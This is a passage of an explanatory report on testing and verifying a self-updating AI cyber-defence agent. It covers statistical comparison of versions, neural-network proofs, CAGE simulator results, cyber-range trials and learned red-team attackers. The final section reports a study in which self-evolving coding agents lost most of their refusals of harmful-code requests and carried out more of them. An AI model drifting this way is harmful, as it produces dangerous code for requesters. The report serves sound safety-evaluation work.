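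Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that could justify such confidence. A maker may have removed known defects, developed the new version with better methods, or added an independent safety monitor that can act when the original system doesn't. The added monitor is the strongest case, because the new system then fails only where the old one would also have failed. But the argument must hold for each requirement separately. If the company adds a second detector that can also isolate machines, the agent will miss fewer intrusions (R2), but it will probably shut down more healthy machines (R3). Weekly retraining doesn't fit any of these three cases well.

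The tester could instead compare the two versions by running both on the same attacks. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) sets out statistical tests for such pass/fail comparisons, including one that counts only the cases where the versions get different results. If the new version wins all of those cases, it needs at least five wins before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, because an equally good version would win five in a row with a probability of 1 in 32. The paper covers agents that repeatedly improve themselves against the same benchmark, which makes lucky results more likely. A maker who tries 20 useless updates, with a 5% risk of error on each, has a 64% chance of seeing at least one that looks like an improvement.

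More often, the two versions will get the same result every time. After 84 identical results, the tester can claim with 95% confidence only that the versions differ in fewer than 3.5% of cases, the same limit that the direct tests gave. Tests alone cannot support a stronger claim that the updated version is no worse. That requires knowing what the update changed.

A company could also refuse any update without statistical proof of improvement. *SGM* (2025) describes such a gate for programs that modify themselves. In one image-recognition example, a change raised accuracy by an average of 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired runs, but one lower bound on the gain was −79.66 points, too low to certify an improvement. The bound is that low because it has to allow for widely varying scores and there were only 25 runs. A strict gate would keep out bad updates, but it would also reject many good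 ones, leaving the company with something close to a fixed defender.

Littlewood and colleagues show that another way of reusing old evidence is optimistic: taking the probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Clean tests rule out a terrible system because it would fail quickly. They rule out much less if the improvement has turned every possible terrible system into a mediocre one, which is more likely to pass. In one of their examples, with 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case failure rate is about two-thirds higher than the one calculated from the old distribution.

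More old evidence can sometimes increase the amount of new evidence needed. In an example from Salako and colleagues about self-driving cars, a longer clean record in one city at first reduces the clean driving needed in the next. Beyond a certain point, lengthening the record increases the driving needed, eventually without limit. This is because an extremely long record makes it likely that the car is nearly perfect in the first city, but the assessor's stated beliefs still allow such a car to be bad in the second.

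In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how many new tests earlier evidence can replace in a similar case, where a self-driving car moves from winter to summer traffic. The assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, because hazardous situations make up 9% of the total in summer and 14% in winter. With these figures, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. The software stays the same, and they leave software updates to future work.

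These methods cover one change, but the company has one every week. If it is 99% sure each time that the new version is no worse, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure that none of a year's 52 updates made things worse. The company has to keep running new tests to make up for this. In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) argue that testing may in practice never end for systems that learn, and they recommend periodic recertification.

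The record may also be unclear. The company may not know whether two machines that the agent shut down were healthy. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) suggests that when assessors can't classify some failures, they should calculate the confidence for every possible classification and use the lowest.

### Proving a property of a neural network

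A mathematical proof can cover every input in a defined range, including inputs that no tester thought of. This would be valuable against attackers, who look for such inputs. For the company's agent, one provable property might be that it never isolates anything if no machine has more than two alerts. The verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, treats the alert counts as unknowns. It tries to prove that the agent's score for isolating a machine stays below its score for waiting for all permitted values. It either finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

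Many neural networks are hard to verify because they consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If the verifier knew which units were passing numbers on, the network would reduce to linear equations, and checking the property would be easy. But each unit has two possible states, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about a 2 followed by 90 zeros. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their tool could handle 300-unit networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions.

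Verifiers rarely have to check every combination. They first calculate a rough upper limit for the score over the whole input range. If the limit is low enough, the proof is finished; otherwise, they split the range into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each one.

This has made it possible to verify much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that one tool answered all 18 questions about VGGNet16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The same tool answered only 62.5% of the questions about vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. On a traffic-sign benchmark it answered 95.6% of the questions, but each of its 43 answers was a counterexample rather than a proof. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty also depends on the network's design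 and on the range of inputs each question covers, and many of these questions cover only small changes to a single picture.

A reinforcement-learning agent for forty machines is probably a good candidate for mathematical proof. If it receives three numbers per machine, it has 120 inputs, far fewer than a picture has pixels. A language-model agent is a much worse candidate, partly because of its size. A proof also requires a defined range of inputs, and there is no numerical definition of "all log files that describe a harmless backup".

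Even a successful proof covers less than the company needs. An agent proved never to isolate a machine with two alerts or fewer may still isolate a healthy machine whose backup sets off fifty. The proof links alerts to actions, but does not cover the machines' real state (R3) or intruders' behaviour (R2). According to Littlewood and Strigini, the fundamental limit of proofs is that they apply to a formal description of a product and its environment, and that description may be wrong. Better proof techniques do not remove that problem.

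R1 suits proof much better because it depends only on the agent's own actions. Instead of verifying the network, the company can prove the same property for a small guard that blocks forbidden actions.

### What an update does to a proof

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) lists rigidity among the limits of formal methods, because any change to the system, and so every retraining, may invalidate the proofs unless engineers apply the methods again. The straightforward solution is to rerun the verifier every week. If that takes a few hours, the company is far better off than with tests, because the result applies to this week's version and doesn't depend on luck or on last week's record.

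If the verifier takes longer than a week, the company needs to reuse part of the old proof. Suppose the old proof shows that the score for isolating is always at least 0.4 below the score for waiting. If the update changes neither score by more than 0.1 anywhere in the input range, the gap is still at least 0.2 and the property still holds. If each score may have changed by 0.3, the gap could have disappeared, and the verifier has to start again. Finding how far the scores have moved is itself a verification problem, though often an easier one when the old and new networks are nearly the same.

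Verifiers can also reuse the old proof's splits of the input range, which are likely to work again. In 2023, Shubham Ugare and colleagues reported that this made verifying an updated network 2.4 times faster on average for image classifiers, and 3.8 times faster for the aircraft networks. These speedups are useful, but a proof that takes a year would still take months. The updates they studied were also small, such as storing the weights with less precision, while a week of retraining could change the network much more. A maker could limit each update so that the old margin still covers it, but the agent would then learn more slowly.

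### What undecidability rules out

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Henry Rice later extended this result to practically every question about what a program does. Leahy and colleagues expect that some of the properties people want from autonomous systems may also be undecidable, meaning that no procedure always gives the right answer.

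These results concern procedures that have to work for all programs, and they don't rule out proofs about a particular program. A ten-line guard that counts shutdowns and blocks the fourth in an hour is easy to verify. The results don't apply to a neural network with fixed weights, because it does a fixed number of calculations for each decision and a computer can represent only a finite number of inputs. Such networks are hard to verify because of the amount of computation required.

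Undecidability matters more for an agent that writes and runs its own code, or whose maker may replace any part of it. No checker could correctly sort every possible update into safe and unsafe, but the maker can require a proof that each update preserves a given property, and reject any that lack one. The checker then never accepts an update that breaks that property, but it will reject some harmless updates because nobody could find a proof.

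### AI-written proofs and the specification

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but could not yet do so for any. Proofs have since given that assurance for at least one system, seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers proved that the code does what its specification requires. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, which explains why few companies have done the same.

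Language models can now do part of the work of writing proofs. They are well suited to it because a proof checker immediately accepts or rejects each step, providing the clear sign of success that Chismon found missing in network defence. The checker accepts only valid steps, so it doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Writing proofs should therefore take much less labour, as should verifying guards, update mechanisms and other ordinary code around an agent. It is less clear how much the total effort of producing verified software has fallen, because writing proofs is only one part of it. The saving is smaller for large neural networks, where verification mainly requires computing time.

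Somebody still has to write the specification, and a proof checker can't determine whether it expresses what the company wants. Leahy and colleagues observe that people expect a human decision-maker to do what is "reasonable", which is very difficult to turn into a set of requirements. Even R1, the simplest of the company's rules, can be specified in a way the company didn't intend. If the programmer applies its limit of three machines an hour to each clock hour, the agent could switch off three machines at 9:59 and three more at 10:00. A proof would confirm that the agent obeys the rule even though six people would lose their computers within a minute.

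Asking a model would probably reveal the ambiguity, but only the company can decide whether six machines in a minute is acceptable during an attack. It can then use the same specification for every weekly version until the network or the business changes.

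## Tests in simulators and on cyber ranges

A proof can settle R1 but not R2 or R3, which have to be tested by letting the agent defend a network. Most researchers do this in a simulator because real machines are too slow. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) mentions an attack agent whose training games each took 20 to 30 minutes on a small network of virtual machines. A million such games, played one after another, would take at least 38 years.

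### How the CAGE challenges score a defender

CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is the simulator that researchers use most. Defence researchers from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the US use it to run the CAGE challenges, competitions in which teams submit defender agents. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the second challenge, CAGE 2. The agents defend a factory's network of 13 machines in three subnets. The first subnet contains ordinary user computers, the second the servers that support them, and the third the operational server that the factory depends on to run.

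The attacker starts with full control of one user computer and tries to reach the operational server. For each machine on the way, it has to find the machine, list its services, exploit a flaw in one of them, and turn that limited access into full control. The defender chooses one of 145 actions at each step. It can examine a machine, plant a decoy, remove an intruder or restore a machine to a clean state. Removing fails once the intruder has full control. Restoring still works then, but it costs a point. The defender's score for each step is

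R = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − b − 10 × i

where h is the number of ordinary machines under the attacker's full control and s the number of servers. The term b is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The formula subtracts 1 from h because the defender can't remove the attacker from its first machine. A perfect defender scores zero. One disruption of the operational server costs as much as ten restorations, or as leaving one user computer to the attacker for 100 steps.

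Each agent faces three scripted attackers. B-line knows the network and takes the shortest route. Meander explores one subnet thoroughly before moving to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender leaves a healthy network alone. The organisers ran 1,000 games for each attacker at lengths of 30, 50 and 100 steps, and added up the average scores.

A defender that did nothing scored −3,112 in total, and one that acted at random scored −2,016. A simple rule that only restored machines scored −824, and a standard reinforcement-learning agent scored −95. The winning team, from Cardiff University, scored −54.57. Wolk and colleagues at Apple came second with −57.14. They also trained a defender that was given perfect information and the attacker's identity. It scored −54.73, which suggests that the best entries had little room to improve.

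These averages can hide rare but severe failures. The Cardiff agent lost an average of 16.6 points in 100-step games against Meander. An agent that lost 15 points in 99% of games and 175 points in the other 1% would have the same average, but in that 1% it would probably let the attacker disrupt the factory repeatedly. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend that testers also record which machines the attacker reaches, how often, and where the defender acts.

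Some scores also reflect faults in the simulator. *CybORG++* (2024) lists several in CAGE 2. Some of the defender's actions did not work as intended, only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty, and on some machines the defender was much less likely to see an attack. These faults probably influenced what the agents learned. For example, an agent could have learned to neglect a machine because losing it often brought no penalty.

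CAGE 2 also has no action for cutting a machine off from the network, which is probably the action a company's agent would use most. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) added it, along with patching and reconnecting machines, in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*. They write that nobody uses agents trained in CybORG on operational networks, mainly because real attackers and defenders don't have a fixed list of actions.

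Later challenges were more realistic. In CAGE 4, five defenders protect different parts of a larger network. Simulated users work on it and occasionally let the attacker in by falling for a phishing email, as *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) explains. The defenders lose points whenever a user can't work, and *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) notes that this applies whether the attacker or a defender caused the problem. This scoring is much closer to R3 than CAGE 2's, which deducts one point for restoring any machine, however many people depend on it.

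Learned agents did less well in these harder competitions. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) reports that the best entries in CAGE 3, which involved a network of drones, used hand-written rules. In CAGE 4, the best learned agent came fifth.

### Why a good score may not transfer

In CAGE 2, agents can train on the same network and against the same attackers that the organisers use for scoring. Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) note in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* that such "singleton" testing is common in this field. It shows whether an agent has learned its training problem, but not how it copes when the problem changes. This is a drawback for agents that defend a company's network, which changes whenever somebody adds a computer. Chess programs don't have this problem because the board is always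 the same, as King, Bowman and Huang (2025) point out in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

Wolk and colleagues tested their agents on three altered versions of the CAGE 2 network. Two versions changed only the order in which the simulator lists the machines in certain subnets. The third added paths from one subnet to two machines in another. All the agents did worse on the altered networks. The agents also did worse overall against a new attacker, even though it was less efficient than the ones they had trained against.

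The order matters because a typical agent receives one long list of numbers in which, for example, the seventh group always describes the same server. The agent learns how to respond to the seventh group, regardless of which machine it describes. When King and colleagues shuffled the whole list, the score of one of their own agents that relied on fixed positions fell to −1,951, close to the −1,999 scored by choosing actions at random.

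Their two other agents changed by less than 2%. These agents use a graph neural network, which represents the computer network as machines and the connections between them. It does the same calculation for every machine, using the states of that machine and its neighbours, and then scores each possible action on that machine. The order of the machines makes no difference, and an extra machine only adds a few more scores. Adding one machine hardly affected these agents, but both struggled when King and colleagues added eight user computers.

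King and colleagues also slowed down B-line and Meander by making them do nothing about half the time. In the worst case, the Cardiff agent's losses became about 21 times as large, even though a slower attacker should be easier to defend against. That agent first predicts which attacker it is facing and then hands control to a specialist for that attacker. Against the slow Meander, it chose the B-line specialist. As expected, a graph-based agent lost about half as many points to the slow B-line as to the normal one.

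On the unaltered network, the two flexible agents scored −60.1 and −62.1, somewhat worse than Cardiff's −54.6. A company that bought the competition's winner would have got the agent that a slower intruder can confuse. King and colleagues work for Cybermonic, which entered an agent in CAGE 4, and they chose the comparison themselves. But they published their code, so others can check the comparison.

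Attack agents can be just as fragile. Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, had agents steal data from a simulated company network and changed only the machines' network addresses. The agents that needed training learned on five sets of addresses, and all of them then faced a sixth:

| Attack agent | Games won with the new addresses |
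|---|---|
| Large language model, with no training for the task | 95% |
| Agent that remembers machines by role instead of address | 66% |
| Language model that passes its analysis to smaller trained models | 52% |
| Agent that may practise on the new network first | 40% |
| Random choice | 6% |
| Standard reinforcement learning, two versions | 2–3% |
| Reinforcement learning on a text description of the network | 0% |

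The agent in the last row had won every game in training. It converted the description of the network into numbers that changed completely when the addresses changed, even if the situation was otherwise the same. The two standard agents never saw the addresses, yet they won only 2–3% of games, compared with 25–35% when they trained and played on the same network. The language model lost 13 of 263 games, 12 of them because it kept proposing invalid actions. None of these agents faced a defender, so their success rates against a defended network could be much lower.

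This fragility can also mislead people who test defenders. If the company renumbers its network and then retests its defender with the same trained attack agent, the attack agent may stop working, and the defender will get an excellent result without having done anything.

### The sim-to-real gap

New addresses are a small change compared with moving from a simulator to a real network. The difference in an agent's performance between the two is called the sim-to-real gap, and Hicks and colleagues divide its causes into a virtualisation gap and a modelling gap. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and the real ones. A more realistic cyber range reduces this gap but not the modelling gap, which arises when programmers turn network events into the observations, actions, rewards and time steps that the agent works with.

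Virtual test environments often have no simulated users, so an agent may learn to stop attackers by disrupting normal traffic that people would need for their work. The simulated attackers also often follow the same script every time, which produces defenders that fail against attackers who behave differently.

A simulator may tell the agent directly that an attacker controls a machine. Hicks and colleagues call such observations "magic" because no real detector can provide them. The opposite mistake is to give the agent less information than a human analyst would have. For example, an agent that receives only one bit per machine can't tell a failed login from a stolen password.

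Many simulators also simplify time by having the attacker and the defender take turns and making every action last one step. On a real network, restoring a machine may take an hour, and the attacker doesn't wait. This can change which action is right. Under the reward scheme described earlier, the agent loses 2 points a step for a compromised machine and 1.1 points for restoring it. If restoration is instant, an agent with ten steps left should restore any machine that is more than 5.5% likely to be compromised. If restoration takes five steps and the penalty continues until it is finished, restoring the machine avoids only five steps of penalty, so the threshold doubles to 11%. An agent trained with instant restorations would therefore interrupt people unnecessarily by restoring machines that are between 5.5% and 11% likely to be compromised.

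Training games also end after a fixed number of steps, so what happens afterwards doesn't affect an agent's training. Real intruders may stay hidden for months. No amount of retraining in the same simulator can fix this. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to compare the simulator with real or emulated systems early, checking that the same actions are possible and have the same effects.

### A Swedish test with 37 machines

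In September 2026, Nyberg and colleagues published a test of learned defenders on a cyber range that belongs to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Their network had 37 virtual machines in four subnets, while all the earlier range studies they reviewed used fewer than ten machines. The network imitated an organisation that orders spare parts and pays salaries. Simulated users exchanged emails, opened files and logged in to other machines, and a simulated administrator occasionally ran commands.

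An automated attacker called Lore had two hours to break into as many machines as it could. On its "Guided" setting, Lore headed for the payroll server by the fastest route, while on "Exploratory" it chose targets more randomly and also attacked staff computers. The defender received any new alarms every 30 seconds and could switch a machine off or block traffic between that machine and the other subnets.

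Nyberg and colleagues used a cost function to compare the defenders. An outside party had rated each kind of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At each time step, each machine the attacker controlled added its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the total. Each machine the defender had switched off added its availability rating, and each blocked machine added half its availability rating.

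They trained two versions of a graph-based agent in a simulator, one with accurate alarms and one with 1% false alarms and 1% missed ones. They compared both with a hand-written rule that acted against any machine with an alarm, with no defence at all, and with five people experienced in analysing logs. The people used an alarm dashboard and had the same two actions. With the simulated users at work, the average costs were as follows:

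| Defender | Exploratory: total cost | Part caused by the defender | Guided: total cost | Part caused by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2,875 | 1,069 | 2,956 | 815 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 8,597 | 5,565 | 5,812 | 4,157 |
| No defence | 10,875 | 0 | 2,883 | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | 12,157 | 10,107 | 9,525 | 8,046 |
| Agent trained with accurate alarms | 14,270 | 12,456 | 13,205 | 11,770 |

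Only the agent trained with false alarms beat the rule. The other learned agent had the worst total, even though it kept the attacker out better than all the others except the people facing Exploratory, who did slightly better. It would do well on R2 and very badly on R3. A staff computer has an availability rating of 5, so switching one off for all 240 half-minute steps counts as a loss of 1,200. Against Guided, this agent did as much damage as switching off ten of the 16 staff computers for the whole two hours. The people's interventions did less damage than switching off one computer for that long.

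Against the Guided attacker, doing nothing worked about as well as the three people who faced it did, and better than every automated defender. Guided took over few valuable machines, so almost any response cost more than the damage it prevented. Nyberg and colleagues calculated that intrusions would have to cost roughly 30% more before any of the agents was worth using against Guided. Against the Exploratory attacker, a learned agent would still be worth using if intrusions cost 30% less.

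False alarms explain most of the difference between the agents and the people. In runs without an attacker, the chance of a false alarm of a given kind at each step was 1.7%. It rose to 3.3% when the simulated users were working, over three times the rate used in training. Against the Guided attacker, the simulated users raised the better agent's penalties by about 80% and roughly doubled the rule's. The people let Guided do slightly more damage than the agents did, but they recognised more of the false alarms and left those machines running.

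The test probably overstates how much a false alarm would harm a company, because the defenders had no way to reconnect a machine. If they wrongly disconnected one in the first minute, they lost points for the next two hours. In a real office, somebody would complain and get the machine reconnected.

The samples are also small. Three people faced Guided and two faced Exploratory. Each automated defender had about 30 runs, or seven or eight for each combination of attacker and users. The better agent's cost against Exploratory had a standard deviation of 4,745, so its lead of about 2,300 over doing nothing could be luck. Against Guided, its lead over the rule is much more certain, since both costs varied by less than 1,000.

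Before each run, Nyberg and colleagues randomly removed some of three machines from the network, which made no significant difference to any defender. The agents also accept new machines without retraining, which removes one of the obstacles that experts described in 2023. However, the range test did not add any machines, so it did not measure how well the agents defend them.

Nyberg and colleagues also listed what went wrong in their tests. In several runs, Lore was not working properly, and they thought the defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault only when they compared the defenders with no defence, and afterwards they began each day with an undefended run to check that Lore was working. In an early version, blocking a machine also blocked its alarms, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. The simulated users kept turning machines back on after the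 defender had switched them off. Because of an unnoticed mistake, the machine where Lore started had no alarm software throughout the evaluation.

The broken attacker is the most worrying of these faults because it made the defenders look effective. A company that tests each weekly version should always include a run without a defender, to confirm that the attack works, and a run without an attacker, to see what the agent does to a healthy network.

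### Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme

Britain has tried to move defender agents from simulators to realistic networks through a four-year programme called Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, funds the programme, and contractors do much of the work.

By August 2024, the programme had carried out twenty of its more mature projects, most of them in simulators. In a simple scenario where the attacker tried to overload a network, a learned agent did better in about half of the cases than a rule written with a human expert. Agents that defended a simulated ship's control systems won more than 95% of games when they saw only 75% of the alarms. Another agent ran on physical equipment, including sensors, a robot and ordinary computers, and blocked several stages of a real attack.

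Some agents coped well with new networks. One group of agents, trained on a network of nine machines, won 93.5% of games on a different nine-machine network, compared with 94.4% for agents trained on that second network. Most projects, however, used no more than five network layouts or attackers, and their agents overfitted to those. The results are encouraging, but they come largely from the contractors who built the agents and are over two years old.

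In April 2025, QinetiQ described a six-phase test process that it had developed for Dstl. Three other companies trained the agents, and QinetiQ evaluated them, first in the PrimAITE simulator. The best agent then went on to PalisAIDE, which uses virtual machines and real hardware. Both environments represented a military communication network with several kinds of users and two kinds of attackers.

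QinetiQ measured whether the users could still achieve their objectives, rather than the reward that the agents had trained on. This avoids the circular test of scoring an agent on the measure it has learned to maximise. The evaluators compared the network in normal operation, under attack without a defender, and under attack with one. They also ran the agent without an attack, to see whether it interfered with the users' work. That comparison is the closest of the four to R3.

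The move to PalisAIDE revealed differences in how the two environments were set up, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. Hicks and colleagues cite James Short, who worked on the programme, as saying that the transfer had some success but required a lot of engineering. QinetiQ's announcement includes no scores, so outsiders can't tell how much performance the agent lost. The company also sells testing services, so it has an interest in presenting the process as a success. Still, the design is sound, and a company could copy most of it on a smaller scale.

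### Attackers who adapt

The attackers in most of these tests follow fixed strategies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2024) uses a less predictable one that starts as Meander and switches to B-line after a random number of steps. This is a better test than either attacker alone, but the switch doesn't depend on what the defender does. A real intruder would notice which actions trigger a shutdown and avoid them, or could trigger false alarms on purpose. In the Swedish test, ordinary users alone caused one agent to disable much of the office.

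*A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) describes an attacker that learns by playing against a particular defender. A language model regularly chooses a goal, such as which machine to attack and how much risk to take, and a reinforcement-learning component chooses the individual actions. The attacker gains a point for every point the defender loses, plus bonuses for progress, such as 5 points for breaking into a machine. It played against five copies of the defender that Shaikh and colleagues consider the strongest published for CAGE 4.

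Shaikh and colleagues report that the combined attacker was effective, while language models alone could not sustain an attack through all its stages. The language model that Ondřej and colleagues tested succeeded 95% of the time, but it faced no defender and played games of at most 100 steps, whereas CAGE 4 games last 500 steps and the defenders fight back. The models that Shaikh and colleagues tried had at most 70 billion parameters, so today's best models might do considerably better.

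If a learning attacker beats the company's agent, the company has found a real weakness, at least in the simulator. But as with human testers, the results don't give a failure rate for real use, because the share of attacks that succeed depends on how long the attacker trained. The attacker might succeed in 2% of attacks after 1,000 practice games and in 30% after 100,000. Nobody knows which figure is closer to what a determined criminal would achieve, and more runs against fixed attackers would not resolve this.

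Comparisons between versions of an agent are more reliable. The company can train the same attacker from scratch against last week's version and this week's, with the same amount of practice each time. The attacker needs fresh training because one that learned to beat the old version may not find the new one's weaknesses. If it succeeds much more often against the new version, the company should reject the update, even though neither success rate predicts what will happen in service. The company also needs to keep this attacker out of the agent's own training. Hicks and colleagues recommend training attackers and defenders against each other, which should produce stronger defenders, but an agent that has practised against the attacker used to test it will get a misleadingly high score.

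## Experiments on behaviour that appears only in use

A comparison of two versions shows how they behaved when tested. After release, the agent's training continues, its memory fills up and attackers invent new techniques, so it may later behave in ways no test showed. Researchers have mostly studied these causes one at a time, often outside cyber defence, in settings such as computer games and simulated cars.

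### Learning new tasks and forgetting old ones

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator to park a car in four kinds of space, one after another: perpendicular, two diagonal angles, and parallel. Each kind got 500,000 training steps. The researchers measured catastrophic forgetting by taking an agent's success rate on a task at the end of the sequence, subtracting its rate just after learning that task, and averaging the result over the first three tasks.

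The result for PPO, a training method also common in cyber defence, was −0.904. This means the agents lost about 90 percentage points of success on tasks they had already learned, although only the angle of the parking spaces had changed.

PPO discards its training examples after each round of learning. Another method, SAC, stores the last million steps and keeps learning from them. It still parked well in perpendicular spaces until about step 1.25 million, when new examples had replaced half of the stored perpendicular ones. When Nolle and colleagues mixed the four tasks at random, every method did about as well as when it trained on each task separately. The neural networks were therefore large enough to learn all four skills, and the forgetting came from the order of the data. A technique that limits changes to important weights improved PPO's score only slightly, to −0.764 at best.

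The company's agent learns from its records in the order they arrive, as the parking agents did. Suppose its maker stores the last 26 weeks of records and deletes the oldest first. If real intrusions happen at random, twice a year on average, there is a 37% chance (e⁻¹) at any time that the stored records contain none. The maker could easily avoid this by keeping the records of every intrusion permanently.

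Intrusion detectors can also forget earlier attacks as they learn new ones. Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, simulated networks of small connected devices under four kinds of attack. Each attack had three variants and ran on four sizes of network, which made 48 situations for a detector to learn in sequence. Replaying stored examples gave the best detection overall. Detectors trained with a method that protects important weights forgot almost nothing but detected attacks less well. So a maker who reports only how little an agent forgets hasn't shown how well it performs, because an agent that never learned anything new would also forget nothing.

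### Changing a defender without retraining it

A maker can avoid this kind of forgetting by leaving the weights unchanged and adjusting the agent's choices afterwards. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues tried this in a modified version of CAGE 2 in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (October 2026). They added a login server, a database server and a web server that the usual reward does not cover. An agent trained on that reward never acted to protect them.

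They then combined the agent's policy π₀ with a second policy π₁, which favours actions that protect whatever the operator cares about most: confidentiality, integrity or availability. The combined policy is

π = (1 − α) × π₀ + α × π₁

where α is between 0 and 1. In the "adaptive" version, α is 1 while an attacker is affecting one of the relevant servers and 0 the rest of the time. The operator can change priorities during an attack without retraining anything.

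On a network of 16 machines, with confidentiality as the priority, the adaptive version reduced the damage score for the three servers from 0.61 to 0.28, but it lost 970 points on the usual reward, compared with 588 for the original agent. An agent retrained with a bonus for protecting the servers did better than the adaptive version on both measures, with a damage score of 0.27 and a loss of 723 points.

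Retraining was much less effective on larger networks. With availability as the priority, the retrained agent chose a suitable action in 89% of steps on 16 machines but only 6% on 46. The adaptive version stayed at just over 50%. But on 46 machines it lost 11,206 points on the usual reward, compared with 2,102 for the original agent. It protected the larger network's nine login, database and web servers well but left much of the rest to the attacker.

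Mujtaba and colleagues re-tested their method against attackers that the agents had not met in training, and on networks of up to 61 machines. But they trained a separate agent for each network size, so the results do not show what happens when a company adds machines to a network that an agent already defends. They ran all the tests in the simulator and did not check whether a limit verified for the original policy still holds for the combined one. Their formula for π₁ gives every possible action at least a small probability. If the agent picks its actions at random from the combined policy, a proof that π₀ never restores the login server no longer applies to the agent's behaviour. The company would have to check R1 again, even though nobody had changed the weights.

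### The same system in a changed world

Researchers have long known that malware detectors become less accurate as malware changes. In 2019, Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues published *TESSERACT*, a study of about 129,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. Earlier researchers had often split apps into training and test sets at random, regardless of year, so a detector could learn from malware newer than the apps it was tested on. One well-known detector had an F1 score of about 0.9 when tested this way. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. When the team trained the detector only on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the following 24 months, its average score was below 0.6.

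The decline has continued with newer malware. Standard detectors lose accuracy over the years on *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Research on security agents has been slow to account for this. *SoK* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security and found that nearly half did not deal adequately with changing conditions.

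When an agent acts on alerts, a less reliable detector can change all of its later behaviour. Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026), in *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, measured this in CAGE 2 by giving the attacker two new actions. One floods a machine with traffic. The other is a stealthy exploit that the defender's monitoring detects 10% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary exploit. An attacker has to break into at least two machines to get from the user computers to the operational server. If each break-in is detected independently, monitoring misses both ordinary break-ins in 0.25% of attacks and both stealthy ones in 81%.

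Nobody knew the best way to use the new actions, so Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers to find out. They used a graph-based defender from King and colleagues, first unchanged and then retrained against a mixture of the learned attacker and the two old ones, B-line and Meander:

| New attacker actions | Share of steps with the server disrupted, unchanged defender | Same, retrained defender | Points lost to B-line, unchanged defender | Same, retrained defender |
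|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 14.9 | 17.8 |
| Flooding | 43% | 0% | 14.9 | 19.1 |
| Stealthy exploit | 71% | 8% | 14.9 | 24.9 |
| Both | 63% | 0% | 14.9 | 21.2 |

Retraining clearly worked, though the defender got somewhat worse against B-line. Potteiger and colleagues call this loss marginal, which seems fair compared with the hundreds of points the unchanged defender lost to the new attackers. More seriously, the retrained defender was tested against the same attacker it had trained against, so its results are probably too good.

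An attacker trained against Cardiff's competition-winning agent disrupted the operational server in 66% of steps without any new actions, while B-line and Meander never disrupted it. The Cardiff agent already had this weakness when it won the competition, but thousands of scored games had not revealed it.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory, tools or workflow

A language-model agent can change faster than a retrained network, because it may save a new note or tool after every task. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how such changes affect an agent's safety. They had a coding agent work through three rounds of ordinary software problems and save the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its prompt. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose less,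 from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it tried and failed at many of the requests it no longer refused.

A change of workflow had a similar effect. To improve another coding agent's results, an automatic optimiser rearranged its steps so that it produced three answers and combined them into one. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

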